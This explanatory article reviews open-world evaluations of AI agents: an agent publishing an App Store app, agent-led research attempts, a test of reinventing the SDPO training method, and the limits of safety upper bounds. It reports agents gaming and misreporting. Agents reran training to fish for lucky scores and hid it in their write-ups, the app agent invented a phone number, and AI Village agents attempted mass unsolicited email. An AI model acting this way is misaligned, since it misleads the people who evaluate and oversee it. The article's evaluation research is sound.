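The first CRUX agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy of publishing, which coding benchmarks leave out, than in the code. A developer has to get signing certificates, put a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's forms and respond to its reviewers.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program for long-running agents. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue.

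In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. OpenClaw crashed once, Apple prevents programs from clicking through sensitive windows such as two-factor authentication, and a person had to approve the release. The avoidable one came when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent found a stored key that let it continue without logging in.

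Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory lapse rather than a lack of ability. That is fair if the question is whether the agent can deal with Apple's systems. But for someone who wants to leave an agent alone for ten days, losing the login details is as much of a problem as not knowing how to use them.

Building and submitting the app cost $25. The other $975 or so paid for checking whether Apple had made a decision, partly because the researchers had set OpenClaw to check every five minutes instead of every 30. During the wait, the agent began handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, although nobody had asked it to save money. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

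Worse, the log also shows that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, even though it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number. They disclosed the test because capable models increasingly recognise tests anyway.

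The finished app's sound switch does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so approval is weak evidence of quality, but it does show that the agent could get an app through the process. Because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, the study didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

This result matters to Apple because spammers could use the same setup. A spammer would pay for the setup once, then about $25 per app plus the cost of waiting. The researchers think a better setup could cut the cost of waiting tenfold. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it.

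### A compiler that divided its readers

People can agree on what an agent produced and still disagree about what it proves, as they did with a C compiler that cost $20,000 to make. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write the compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of existing tests. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and the game Doom. But the code it produced was less efficient than that of GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, bug fixes started breaking working features. The first problem reported on its public page was that "Hello world", the program beginners write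 first, did not compile.

Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents could do before and saw months of expert engineering finished in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues blame the split on the lack of a clear statement of what the experiment was meant to measure. The experiment was a clear success as a test of whether agents can work productively for weeks on a well-specified task, but closer to a failure as a test of whether they can write software good enough for everyday use.

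Their first recommendation to evaluators follows from this case, and the other five from the app release and a survey of ten earlier projects:

1. Specify the construct, and state what would follow from a success.
2. Let people remove incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did it.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent while it works, for example with a second agent that flags odd behaviour. In AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals for months, some tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
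5. Do dry runs first, so that faults in the setup don't spoil the main result.
6. Report the cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have helped.

A monitor might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple. The researchers found it only when they read the log afterwards.

### Two research questions from unpublished papers

Apple's forms set out each step for the agent, but a research project has no equivalent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

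Other groups have tested AI systems that do research by submitting the systems' papers to conferences. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a poor measure. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

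The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about the personas that language models can adopt, how they are structured and how well people can control them. The other is about detecting when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer hold. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent again ran in OpenClaw, but now with Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, separate credit for experiments and full access to the web.

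The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. One agent also repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 researchers' collaborators who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

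Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the paper on changing data got a 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on changing data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa called the persona paper's experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them before review.

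According to the logs, the agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but went wrong by dropping them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but ended it after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never found a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left.

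The agents had to send their drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a human researcher might have started again. They also forgot instructions as the days passed, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

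Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of their co-authors prefer other explanations, such as sticking to an early belief. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, they gave the question about changing data to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. A loop sent the model back to work whenever it stopped early. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

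The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. But bias is unlikely to explain such low marks, because any grader would fault a paper for hand-picking data or exceeding the page limit.

A fair human comparison is harder to define. The original authors had months, and the study has no grades for, say, a doctoral student who had six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped, since the agents didn't use the time they had. That is convincing for this setup, but the agents might have done better if they had been forced to keep exploring. The researchers tried to require 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but they let a subagent waive the rule. They also required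 every run to end in a paper, which may have pushed the agents towards writing up negative results.

Letting an agent choose its own topic doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers on them. AI reviewers, which nobody had checked against human decisions, rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but low in novelty.

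### Reinventing a training method

Research can also have a numerical target, which makes the result easier to grade. Owen and Bye tested whether an agent could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Human researchers had recently published SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), and the agent had never seen it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program learns little more than that the attempt failed. SDPO also gives the model feedback, such as the error message. The model then recalculates how likely it would have been to write each part of its original attempt given that feedback. Parts that are now unlikely are probably the mistakes, and training moves the model towards the revised probabilities. This requires neither a stronger model as a teacher nor a fresh attempt.

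Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, the baseline. The result can be written as a share of the human method's gain:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 40 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a new method that scored 43 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

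On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Its result is a poor guide to the best Anthropic could do, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

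Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by luck. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both agents also described methods at length without making clear that those methods had little effect or already existed.

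Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating and found no significant cases. Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the Kirgis study it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. One possible reason for the difference is that Owen and Bye asked it to raise a number, while Kirgis and colleagues asked it for a paper that would persuade a reader. The instructions and agent programs also differed, so this is only a guess.

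By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 received the full text of the paper in a separate trial but also fell short of the original result.

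These later trials complicate the claim that agents can already do the engineering of AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied ran hundreds of experiments without crashing. Getting a delicate method to work as well as its inventors did is a different skill, and the newer models lacked it even though they knew the answer.

The test sets a high standard because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had already succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try never become papers, and a human team with the same 3,000 hours might also have achieved far less than 100%. Results on one human method also don't show how agents would do on others, so Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with more methods.

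Agents do much better when they can improve a score on a fixed measure step by step and don't need a new idea. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tests in which agents beat expert humans, including one on training a small language model faster. But after its own tests of this kind, the AI company Prime Intellect reported that no run had produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

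### Objections to studying so few runs

A study of one run is easy to dismiss as an anecdote. Kapoor and colleagues reply that only averages need large samples, and that an app in the App Store proves an agent can put one there. This is a good answer when the agent succeeds. It is a poor one when the agent fails, because a single failure is compatible with a high success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

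highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails its only run, its true success rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 45% after five straight failures and 14% after 20. Kirgis and colleagues had only five runs, including two early pilots with weaker settings, so counting failures can't support their conclusion that agents aren't yet capable of such research. The logs are better evidence, because they show the same errors of judgement across different questions, models and agent programs.

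Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations can't rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of one agent than between two different agents. A company choosing between Claude and GPT still needs a benchmark or a trial on many of its own tasks.

When people help an agent, it is hard to tell how much of the credit the agent deserves. In one project from their survey, researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Left alone, both agents found ways to satisfy the stated goal without doing what the researchers wanted. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to document every intervention, which would show readers what the people did but not how much of the success was due to them. The problem is smaller for the app, where people mostly restarted a program and gave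 approvals. It doesn't arise for the two research papers, which failed despite an extra day and a request for clearer writing.

Open-world evaluations are also hard to repeat. An agent that releases an app next year may find a description of this experiment online, and Apple may have changed its forms. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because the standard conditions that make benchmarks repeatable also make them unrealistic. They suggest publishing the logs so that other researchers can at least check the claims. But the log of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and no reader will catch everything in it. Researchers can't always publish the logs, either. One of the two research papers was still private when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they withheld the agent's log and the paper it produced.

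Many of these projects also come from companies that sell the models, and they get little independent checking. Kapoor and colleagues ask the companies to give outside evaluators early access to new models and legal protection for tests that would otherwise break the terms of service.

### When a test can no longer rule out a danger

AI companies base release decisions partly on upper bounds, meaning evidence that a model's abilities don't exceed a certain level. For example, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 does not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI does treat the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and has added safeguards for those fields.

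A benchmark can support such a statement only while models fail it. If a model can't repair a simple training program, it almost certainly can't run an AI research project by itself. Once it can repair every program in the test, this argument no longer holds, because the model would get the same score whether it was still far from running a project or already able to run one.

Anthropic has reached this point. Kapoor and colleagues quote its statement, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already saturated the tests Anthropic had used to show that previous models were below its next level of dangerous ability. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.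 They knew the model and the job well, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company's own staff supply the evidence that its product is safe to release.

METR had similar trouble estimating time horizons. Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. The estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 60, so a company couldn't use it to show that the model can't do a week's work alone.

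Harder tests would restore the upper bound for a while, but they would be expensive to make. If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, with two people attempting each task to measure its length, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost over a million dollars, and models might become able to saturate the tests before the tests were ready. Two of Epoch AI's benchmark developers discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems, and how AI can speed up the making of new tests, in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* Faster test-making helps people who track progress, since they can wait for the next benchmark, but it helps less with a release decision if the harder test doesn't exist yet.

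Another option is to measure how much a model helps people. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speedup. Everyone had an AI model, so this design avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without one. But it measures only how much more one model helps than the other on one task, not how close either is to working alone.

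Outside auditors can reduce, but not eliminate, the need to rely on a company's word. METR (2026) had access to the model's raw reasoning when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR's time-horizon result also depended heavily on its own decisions about how to treat the model's runs.

Open-world evaluations can disprove a claim that a model is safe but can't prove one. If an agent completed a research project that its human graders accepted, that would show it had the ability. Even many failures would be much weaker evidence that the ability was missing. After 100 failures, a success rate of 3% is still plausible, and at that rate someone who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

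Knowing why an agent failed can make the failure more informative. An agent that keeps misjudging evidence in different setups probably has a real weakness, whereas one that crashed might succeed on another try. But even these findings go out of date. To support their conclusion, Kirgis and colleagues pointed out that leading models had not improved at a complex board game over 30 attempts, despite keeping notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 do improve substantially, over only ten games.

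Better tests can reassure people only as long as models lack the dangerous ability. If a model acquires it, an accurate test will show it. The company will then need safeguards that work against a capable model, or it will have a reason not to release the model.
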